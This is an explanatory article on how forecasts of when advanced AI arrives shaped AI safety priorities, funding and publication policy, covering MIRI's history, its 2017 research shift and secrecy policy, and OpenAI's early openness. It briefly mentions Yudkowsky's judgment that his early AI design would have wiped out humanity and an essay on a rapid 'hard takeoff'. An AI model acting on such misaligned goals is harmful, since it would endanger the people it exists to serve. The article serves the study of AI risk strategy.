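# How past beliefs about AI timelines shaped the priorities of the AI safety field

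## What are AI timelines, and how can a belief about them change safety work?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People in the field mostly prepare for systems that do not exist yet, so they have to guess when those systems will arrive. An AI timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AI with a stated ability will arrive. Since about 2000, these estimates have moved a good deal, in recent years mostly towards earlier dates, and the field has changed what it studies, publishes and funds. How far the changing estimates caused those changes has to be judged decision by decision.

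### A spread of dates

An AI timeline means little unless the forecaster defines what is supposed to arrive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, but writers set different thresholds for it. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has preferred the term transformative AI, which it defines as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Survey researchers have asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser, who led one of the oldest AI safety groups before studying forecasts for Open Philanthropy, tried to define that term more precisely in 2015 and 2016. His version had to match the median paid worker in 95%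 of occupations, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that someone interested mainly in jobs might instead ask about 70% of occupations at human cost, which would be a different event to forecast.

Whatever the event, a timeline is best given as probabilities spread over many years. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed why, using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. He gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than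 25. Ord made his own forecast for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and was already doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median was 2038, with a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 10% chance that it would take more than 100.

People who quote a single date usually leave out the early tail of such a spread, which is the probability on dates well before the median. In a survey published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most cited living AI scientists when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median answers were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2024 for a 10% chance. A respondent could therefore expect AI around mid-century and still see a one-in-ten chance of it arriving within about ten years. Muehlhauser's own 70% range, as of 2016, was 10 to 120 years, and he called it unstable.

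The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. Ord cites AI policy specialist Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, which is what many defenders of long timelines now expect.

### Who was there in 2015

Very few people could then act on such an estimate. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015), an overview of the field from the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, listed two established groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), earlier called the Singularity Institute, did mathematical work on the foundations of safe AI and had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, the latest figure GiveWell had. Three other groups, in Cambridge, Boston and Stanford, were too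 new to have budgets on record. By far the largest sum came from Elon Musk, who had given $10 million to the Boston group, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers. The institute's call for proposals drew more than 300 applications requesting a total of nearly $100 million.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest article first published on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, puts AI safety spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI, and $3.28 million in 2015. The 2014 figure is lower than FHI's and MIRI's combined budgets at least partly because it excludes work on other risks. Of the 2015 money, $1.65 million paid for technical research at non-profits and $0.93 million for strategy work. Industry accounted for $0.70 million, enough for two or three researchers at the article's rough cost of $300,000 each. *AI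 safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025.

In a field of that size, a change of mind at one organisation was a change in the priorities of the field.

### Five ways in which a date changes the work

If human-level AI arrives soon, some research will not finish in time. In 2014, when the median expert estimate for human-level AI was 2040, Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project in which he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years off. He argued that people see distant problems poorly, so specific research done immediately could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on training people or building a movement might yield ten times as much. He advised general preparation first and detailed technical work in later decades. If the wait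 is only five years, most of that advice reverses, because a recruit who starts a doctorate today will barely have finished. Research that must proceed in a long series of steps suffers most, since extra staff cannot do the tenth step before the ninth.

A belief about timelines also affects what kind of AI people expect. If advanced AI is five years away, it will probably descend from current systems, and experiments on those systems should carry over. If it is thirty years away, it may rest on ideas nobody has had yet, and general theory looks like the safer choice. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to matter if timelines are short. Ord illustrates how fast the field changes by pointing out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. According to CEA, MIRI's agenda in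 2014 put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading systems.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect which organisations seem worth influencing. In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, gave rough probabilities for what would be true if AGI arrived before 2030 and if it arrived later. For arrival before 2030, he gave 85% to AGI coming from an organisation already trying to build it, and 70% to national policy having no strong positive effect. For later arrival, he gave 80% to some governments having joined the race, and 85% to China being more likely to lead than in the earlier period. If AGI comes before 2030, it makes sense to work in or near a handful of companies. If it comes later, there is time to draft laws, help junior politicians who will later hold senior office, and build up a safety community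 in China. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes a similar forecast. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, one of the current American leaders in AI very probably builds transformative AI, while by 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

A belief about timelines can change how dangerous it seems to publish safety research. A safety paper may contain a method that also helps people build stronger systems, and so makes dangerous ones arrive sooner. If one paper brings that date forward by six months, it removes 2.5% of a twenty-year preparation period but about 17% of a three-year one. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for secrecy, but they also strengthen the case for publishing, because colleagues need good results quickly. This reasoning only works for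 someone who thinks the date can move, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* criticizes most forecasting research for treating it as fixed and inevitable.

Finally, a funder has to decide how fast to spend. Ord estimated in 2014 that money left in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that spending on recruitment could bring a higher return for a while. A funder who expects advanced AI in thirty years has good reason to hold some money back, while one who expects it in three gains almost nothing by waiting. But spending well at short notice may be difficult. MacAskill and Taylor think that if AI research is fully automated by 2027, the safety community will probably fail to use most of its resources, because new projects and researchers take time to get going, so people would then be scarcer than money.

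### Why the early tail can outweigh the median

None of this requires anyone to think early arrival is likely. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 10% chance, and that work aimed at early arrival would achieve ten times as much if AI came early as work aimed at later dates would achieve if AI came later. Multiplying chance by effect gives 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for the work aimed at early arrival and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for the work aimed at later dates, so the former has a slightly higher expected value. At a 10% chance, the two are equal when the multiplier is nine. The break-even multiplier is nineteen at a 5% chance and four at 20%.

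The multiplier carries the argument, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to estimate it instead of assuming it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at FHI, compared a "soon" problem, AI within 20 years, with a "later" one, AI 20 to 70 years off. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, and he argued that in such a case the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra unit of work then adds less the more work the problem will receive in the end: if the later problem will attract ten times the effort, a unit spent on it counts for a tenth as much. This gives

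value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how relevant today's work is) × (total later effort ÷ total soon effort).

He collected guesses from FHI researchers and took the medians. The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the sooner period as in the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the sooner scenario, and that the later scenario would get ten times as much effort. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the sooner scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though the sooner one was less likely.

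Cotton-Barratt then built a second model that he expected to err the other way. It assumes that work done now attracts more work later, so attention to each problem grows exponentially until someone needs the answer. The value of extra work then depends on how much each problem has already received, and the FHI researchers estimated that the later problem had received three times as much. Since 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, work on the later problem comes out about one and a half times as valuable. Individual guesses at the ratio of total effort ran from 1.4 to 30, a range wide enough for one person's numbers to reverse another's conclusion. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that the models weakly favoured more attention to AI coming soon.

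Funders reasoned similarly, with less math. GiveWell acknowledged in its overview that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that others might do the important work when the danger was nearer. It countered that many surveyed researchers saw a 10% chance of human-level machines within ten years, and that a mature research effort might take years to build. Open Philanthropy likewise estimated publicly in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

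MacAskill and Taylor have since objected that this calculation omits how good the future would be if humanity avoids disaster. They estimate that value to be 30–50% higher if fully automated AI research arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027, which reduces the early multiplier but doesn't eliminate it. They still conclude that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, and that funders should focus on somewhat longer ones.

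### When a belief counts as a cause

The early-tail argument makes it hard to infer a belief from a decision. A funder whose median is 2050 and a funder whose median is 2030 can make the same grant, the first as insurance and the second as a central plan. People with the same forecast can also have reason to set different priorities. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* recommends that staff at leading AI developers concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities. An organisation that replaces its staff may therefore change its priorities without changing its forecast.

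A plausible fit between a timeline belief and a change in safety work is not enough to show that the belief caused the change. The claim also needs a reason that the people involved stated at the time, a change in staff or money that followed, and no better explanation. Reasons given years later tend to be tidier than the ones people acted on. Even reasons stated at the time are imperfect evidence. Muehlhauser found that when he talked someone out of one part of their forecasting model, their overall date rarely moved, and he suspected that it had never depended on the parts they discussed. Staff and money matter because an organisation can announce a new view of the future and go on doing what it did before.

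The hardest of these problems is ruling out other explanations. By CEA's count, spending on safety doubled from $3.28 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016, and spending on academic technical work rose from zero to $1.22 million. The Future of Life Institute's grants, funded mostly by Musk, can explain that growth without any change in the academics' forecasts, though such a change could also have produced it.

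The success of deep learning is a confounder that is harder to rule out. It persuaded many people that AI would come sooner, and it gave safety researchers working systems on which to run experiments. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, a count of notable events in the field, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the total in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. We would expect such a fall if timelines had shortened, but also if researchers had simply gained better systems to experiment on.

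The main decisions to which the test applies are these:

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turns attention to the machine learning systems of the day |
| 2017 | MIRI comes to expect AI sooner and starts a new research programme |
| 2018 | MIRI announces that it will keep most of its new research private |
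| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra completes a compute-based forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| From late 2022 | Effort moves towards policy and governance |
| By 2025 | Leading effective altruist organisations reorganise around AI |

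## How did MIRI's research change when it came to expect AI sooner?

In 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive soon, and that its research priorities would shift as a result. Its founders had originally expected AI much earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, started it as the Singularity Institute in July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to help bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

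### Racing nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), published before the institute existed, set out a route to the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the technological creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved intelligence each time. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, though he said these were not the most likely dates. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and 2010 was his guess at the deadline for building AI first.

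Volunteers were supposed to begin the work by writing an open-source AI architecture. Companies would then build an industry on it, starting with tools that help programmers find errors, and their profits and improvements would speed up the core research. A non-profit institute, with one or two full-time developers at first, would pay for the prototype and for the final project. Soon after the Institute opened, Yudkowsky dropped much of this plan. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources, so a private research team could design it in three stages.

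Yudkowsky's forecasts shortened as he grew more confident in his own design. In *Re: Singularity?*, a September 1999 mailing-list message, he guessed that other AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't in charge, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. By January 2001 a correspondent was teasing him because his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He answered in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001) that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. He gave two main reasons in that thread. He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary networked computers, and he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so he argued that the brain uses enormous parallel hardware for work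 that a fast machine could do one step at a time. In *Re: Posthuman Politics* (October 2001), he gave a 90% probability to the years 2005 to 2020, or to 2025 if nobody organised an effort, and wrote that a Singularity in 2050 was "not worth planning for".

All of that range, from 2005 to 2025, has now passed. Yudkowsky expected AI soon partly because he thought he could build it, so his plan shortened his timeline at least as much as his timeline drove his plan. When his correspondent asked where the designs, money and staff were, he replied that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The Singularity Institute would first need tax-exempt status, then a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, then funding, then the engineers. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reported that it got the exemption, and listed "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's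 early name for what people now call alignment, among the subjects it was analysing.

### A change of mind about morality

According to MIRI's 2024 account of its history, the founders wanted to speed AI up because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, alignment work would be unnecessary, since a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky had looked into the problem and concluded that the assumption was completely wrong.

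Yudkowsky later described how this happened in a series of autobiographical essays. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) begins the story in 2000, with what he took for a minor flaw in his theory. If life turned out to have no meaning, a superintelligence that did only what was right would have no reason to respect anyone's wishes, yet people would still prefer it not to kill them, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute. Yudkowsky therefore tried to specify a backup morality for that case, and had to think for the first time about how a programmer would put a morality into a machine.

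Yudkowsky still regarded this as a precaution. His view changed after 2002, as he recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), while he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen without any thought. He saw that human intelligence, natural selection and his invented effect all narrow the future to a small set of outcomes, which need not be good. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, roughly by converting everything within reach into general-purpose tools that nobody would use.

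Timelines play no part in Yudkowsky's account, which he recalled several years later. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who were there had already corrected him once. Documents from 2001 support him on timelines, though. The Institute was already studying Friendly AI while he still expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, so a change in his timeline did not prompt the work. If anything, urgency discouraged it. Yudkowsky listed the need to create AI before humanity destroyed itself among the excuses he had heard from people who did not want to work on the problem. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he admitted that he had himself been reluctant to stop in 2001, perhaps partly because he flinched from slowing down, but mostly because he wanted to be able to say he was ready to start coding.

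### Theory for an unknown machine

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 it shifted its focus to research. That October, Yudkowsky met Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, to discuss strategy. According to Open Philanthropy's record of the conversation (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, find money for them, and hold research workshops.

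The result was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Its central subject was what MIRI later called embedded agency. A chess program is separate from its game, and no move can change how the program works, but an AI acting in the real world would be part of the world it reasons about. It would be much smaller than its environment, would have to reason about itself, and might contain parts working against each other. Standard theories of rational choice fail under those conditions, and MIRI's researchers looked for replacements.

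Their best-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet worked out. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners can be unsure about a distant digit of pi until they calculate it. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that logical induction had no practical use for machine learning researchers and was not meant to have any. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down such a theory even in principle.

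This is why MIRI could assume so little about how AI would be built. Any reasoner that is part of the world faces these difficulties, whether it runs on neural networks or on something not yet invented. MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about words like "optimization" and "aiming" so that future developers could understand the problem. It did not expect the theorems to tell engineers how to build a safe system. It compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had worked out calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

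MIRI kept agent foundations as a major focus after it came to expect AI sooner. This suggests that long timelines were not its only reason for the research, though such work looks most attractive to someone who thinks AI is distant and its form unknown. In 2016 it also added a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which dealt with systems more like those that companies were already training.

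### The 2017 update

MIRI announced its change of view in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). It listed four pieces of evidence and noted that the list was far from exhaustive:

- AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably take it up.
- AGI was getting more scholarly attention, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had named it as their goal.
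- Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and similar successes suggested that beating the best humans took less conceptual progress than people had expected.

The first three concern talent, ambition and money, which speed up research but don't show how far it has to go. AlphaGo was the only evidence about the difficulty of the problem. Within a few months, Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best ones. MIRI was struck that existing techniques, given a great deal of computing power, ran into so few obstacles on a task where humans rely heavily on pattern recognition. It did not see this as a large conceptual advance, but it lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to match human performance elsewhere.

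That is a reasonable inference, but it generalises a long way from one game. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so a program can practise against itself as often as its owners can afford, which is not true of most human work. Soares touched on this difference in a 2018 discussion of what makes alignment hard, pointing out that AlphaGo reasons about a Go board and not about the world.

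MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, but on average they gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still put medium-to-high probability on AGI not having arrived by then. Even a moderate increase in the chance of early arrival can change which work is worth doing. MIRI published no percentages, but if, for illustration, the chance of AGI before 2035 had risen from 20% to 35%, the break-even multiplier for work aimed at early arrival would have fallen from four to a little under two.

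MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field. The existing ones would therefore have more influence, and MIRI's relationships with them mattered more. It aimed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and the Open Philanthropy Project, and was already working on a joint research project with DeepMind. MIRI also concluded that shorter timelines changed which lines of research could produce results in time, and made it more likely that AGI would resemble the machine learning systems of 2017.

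MIRI said it had already been heading in both directions. After the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in 2016, for example, it had cut back on general outreach to AI researchers in favour of closer work with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. MIRI said the new timeline made it move "more quickly and confidently". Soares handed management and communications work to colleagues so that he could do more research.

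Others in the small field were thinking along similar lines. FHI (2017) reported in its first-quarter update that Nick Bostrom had started a project on the AI safety community's options if timelines turned out to be short.

MIRI also predicted how much progress its public research would make in 2017, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). In its review of 2017, published at the end of 2018, MIRI compared the predictions with the results, under slightly different headings.

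| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, predicted | 2017, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a reasoner inside the world forms beliefs about it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent can trust a more capable successor | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerance of errors in an AI's design | 1 | 1 | 1 | no separate score |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 1 | 2 | 1 | no separate score |

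The predictions were low partly because MIRI was moving researchers onto exploratory work that it would keep private at least through late 2017, so it expected to have fewer new results to show. It also planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017, compared with $1.75 million in 2016. It spent just under $2.1 million. The largest shortfall arose because the researchers on the machine learning agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

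### The engineering programme

In 2017, MIRI reduced its work on its 2016 machine learning agenda, explaining that it had found those problems less tractable than its others. This does not fit well with a simple account in which shorter timelines pushed MIRI towards current AI, because that agenda was the obvious one to expand if AGI was now more likely to resemble existing systems.

In 2018 MIRI described three themes in its new research programme. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. MIRI wanted a replacement whose workings people could understand from the start. The other two themes were to identify parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems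 than researchers had yet put into software. MIRI's engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares still called this "blue sky" research, and conceded that the new optimization methods would not be able to do tasks such as sorting cat pictures any time soon.

Shorter timelines led MIRI to this change because it was pessimistic about deep learning. MIRI believed that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, even after major progress on making such systems more robust. MIRI's *2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) argued that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe afterwards without delays of several years, and that leading developers therefore had to be steered towards safer designs in advance. Someone who believes this and expects AGI soon has reason to look urgently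 for another design, whereas someone who expects AGI soon but thinks neural networks can be aligned would study them instead.

Part of the programme was older than the new forecast. Benya Fallenstein, one of the three researchers whose ideas it drew on, had begun its predecessor around 2015, and Soares had been considering related approaches that same year. MIRI had also said in 2015 that it would like to explore several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team. In 2017 it raised $5.8 million, more than two and a half times the previous year's total. About 42% of that came from cryptocurrency donors during a boom in prices, and Open Philanthropy's contribution rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million. With that much new money, MIRI would probably have expanded even if nobody there had revised a forecast.

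There is still fair evidence that the forecast helped cause the change. MIRI gave its changed strategic picture as a reason at the time, in the spring and again in the December fundraiser, and its staffing and spending then changed accordingly. It planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and its first engineering hires included a former Google engineer with a doctorate in mathematics. Engineers mattered because MIRI thought the new work would go faster as more people joined, whereas the older work could only use an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential" and that many colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning. He also wrote that there was significant disagreement about timelines inside MIRI, so a single institutional forecast is unlikely to have dictated the plan.

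### "Largely failed"

MIRI spent heavily on the attempt. Its 2020 spending was slightly above $7.4 million, about three and a half times the 2017 figure, though that included relocation costs caused by the pandemic. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year. At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

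Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved to different experiments. Work on agent foundations continued. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next directions to differ from those of the wider field, and MIRI did not adopt the methods popular elsewhere.

Soares could not tell whether the programme had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't judge much better, because MIRI kept most of the work private.

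### What the failure counts against

The failure is not evidence against MIRI's timeline belief. None of the three explanations for it bears on when AGI will arrive, since a team can fail to invent a new basis for optimization whether AGI is five years away or fifty. MIRI also claimed only a moderately higher probability of AGI before 2035, which is still years away.

It counts more heavily against the choice of research, and one objection applies whatever went wrong inside MIRI. Replacing gradient descent with something transparent and widely applicable is a very long project. Soares thought the conceptual work behind it was likely to be serial, meaning that some confusions could not be cleared up until others had been. Short timelines hurt that kind of research most, so the new forecast was a reason to doubt the project as well as to hurry it. In the same 2018 document, Soares accepted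 that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would lie in its direct application to deep learning systems, but the most ambitious part of the programme was an attempt to find an alternative to those systems.

MIRI's answer was that if nobody can align systems built by gradient descent, safety research on them achieves little however well it fits the timeline, and a long shot at a new foundation may be the best option left. MIRI also hoped that hiring engineers would shorten the work, and it still put much of its probability on AI arriving after 2035, which might give a slow project time to finish. The argument holds only if MIRI was right that deep learning systems were too opaque to align. The failure of its alternative shows that the alternative was harder than MIRI had hoped, since Soares had written in 2018 that nobody there expected the research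 to die soon, but it doesn't settle whether deep learning systems could be aligned.

The belief about timelines had its clearest effect at the end of the project. Soares said he lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. He wrote that the field was working under a deadline and that it was better to abandon a project moving too slowly to meet it. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. A group that expected AGI in 2080 could have seen the same results as a disappointing start and continued.

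MIRI's timelines did not lengthen after the programme failed. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher who answered 52. MIRI published the poll with its change of priorities from research to policy and communications.

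## Why did some organisations start to publish less?

MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by the time its engineering programme failed. It kept exploratory work private from 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private too unless it had a particular reason to release them. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, predicted in its 2018 charter that it would publish less, and in February 2019 it held back its language model GPT-2. The expectation that AGI would come sooner was one of several reasons for MIRI's secrecy, but it had very little to do with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

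### Does a short timeline favour secrecy?

Publishing a safety result may hasten AGI, but it also saves other safety researchers time. The usual argument for secrecy, that each lost month matters more when fewer remain, leaves out the time saved. Suppose publishing a result brings AGI forward by one month but saves other safety researchers two months of work. If AGI is twenty years away, the field gains the equivalent of one month in 240, or about 0.4% of its preparation time. If AGI is three years away, it gains one month in 36, or almost 3%. If publishing instead brought AGI forward by two months and saved one month of work, the field would lose by the same amounts. On this simple model, a shorter timeline makes the decision more important but doesn't change which decision is right. A shorter timeline would favour secrecy only if it also increased how much secrecy delays AGI or reduced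 the work that publishing saves.

How long withholding an idea delays AGI depends on how soon someone else would discover it. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which describes how carefully an AGI developer might operate, includes a level of token secrecy at which a colleague always objects that "someone else will probably publish a similar idea 6 months later". If the colleague is right, withholding the idea delays AGI by six months at most, and probably by much less, since a company needs many other things besides that idea. But researchers can raise the same objection to keeping almost anything secret, and if they always accept it, they will publish everything.

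Another reason to withhold a result was that a researcher could release it later but could not take back a published one. MIRI drew on something like this in 2017 when it supported a norm for research groups that were unsure whether a result would hasten AGI. Under this norm, they should lean towards keeping the result private unless they had strong reasons to share it. MIRI thought this could also apply to safety research and to small groups.

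### MIRI's private research in 2017

MIRI announced its first step towards publishing less in the same 2017 document in which it said it expected AGI sooner. It was starting on some very preliminary research directions and did not know whether they would also help people build AGI, so it decided to keep that work private until at least late 2017 and to review the decision in the autumn. It wanted to lower the risk of bringing AGI slightly closer, and to spare its researchers from weighing the dangers of every new result. Writing papers also took up researchers' time, although MIRI thought writing was usually worth the time.

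The link to timelines is explicit here, but MIRI was already cautious before its forecast changed. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with an earlier theory of decision-making. She found this striking because logical induction involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

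### Nondisclosure by default

In 2018 MIRI extended the practice to most of its research and called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless MIRI chose to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and attributed the decision to fear of an uncontrolled superintelligence. This was only part of the explanation, as Soares gave several reasons. He said he was explaining his own beliefs, without claiming that every rational person in his position would do the same.

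Many of Soares's reasons concerned how researchers think. MIRI's staff knew that a theoretical insight might one day help someone build a more powerful AI. Soares wrote that many of them, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that these might include most of the deep ideas they needed. MIRI had tried closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, and researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming further. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues straight away and assess its dangers only before sharing it more widely. Soares thought this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly. His evidence was researchers' accounts of their own thinking, which do not show that they got better results.

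Soares also thought that researchers made faster progress when they did not have to explain or justify half-formed intuitions to a wide audience. He compared them to start-up founders who find it useful to work in secret, though he did not consider the gain in focus a major reason to publish less on its own.

Soares added that outsiders would gain little from reading MIRI's early work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's journal, which recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares preferred not to share the research until somebody had distilled it, or until a trustworthy project with good security asked for it. None of this reasoning depends on when AGI will arrive.

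Timelines mattered more to MIRI's sense of urgency. Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research considerably overall, and he wanted to finish it before anyone built AGI. With decades to spare, MIRI could have spent more time explaining its work and recruiting other people to it.

The remaining reason was that MIRI's theories might help make AI more capable, and Soares used two comparisons to show why he couldn't predict whether they would. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. MIRI should distribute its results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but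 publishing them could speed up dangerous research if they were more like probability theory, and it might take years to find out which they were.

Short timelines weakened this part of the case for secrecy. Soares reasoned that if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, new theory would not have time to influence how people built it, so publishing that theory would bring AGI forward very little. Many at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but Soares did not want to commit MIRI to a course that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short", so secrecy was a precaution in case AGI took longer.

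The timing of the policy also depended a good deal on MIRI's circumstances. Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of its drawbacks, and that two of these had since become less serious. Before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought AI safety to wider attention, MIRI had thought it was especially well placed to do outreach. By 2018 it thought that most safety-motivated research activity was already aimed at outreach, and that its own time was better spent on the central technical problems. It was also less short of money. MIRI's changed forecast helps explain its hurry, but a larger field and more money would have made secrecy easier in any case.

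### OpenAI's charter and GPT-2

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, expected from the start that the laboratory would become less open. In an email of 2 January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he discussed an essay about a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI's abilities. The concern was that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment.

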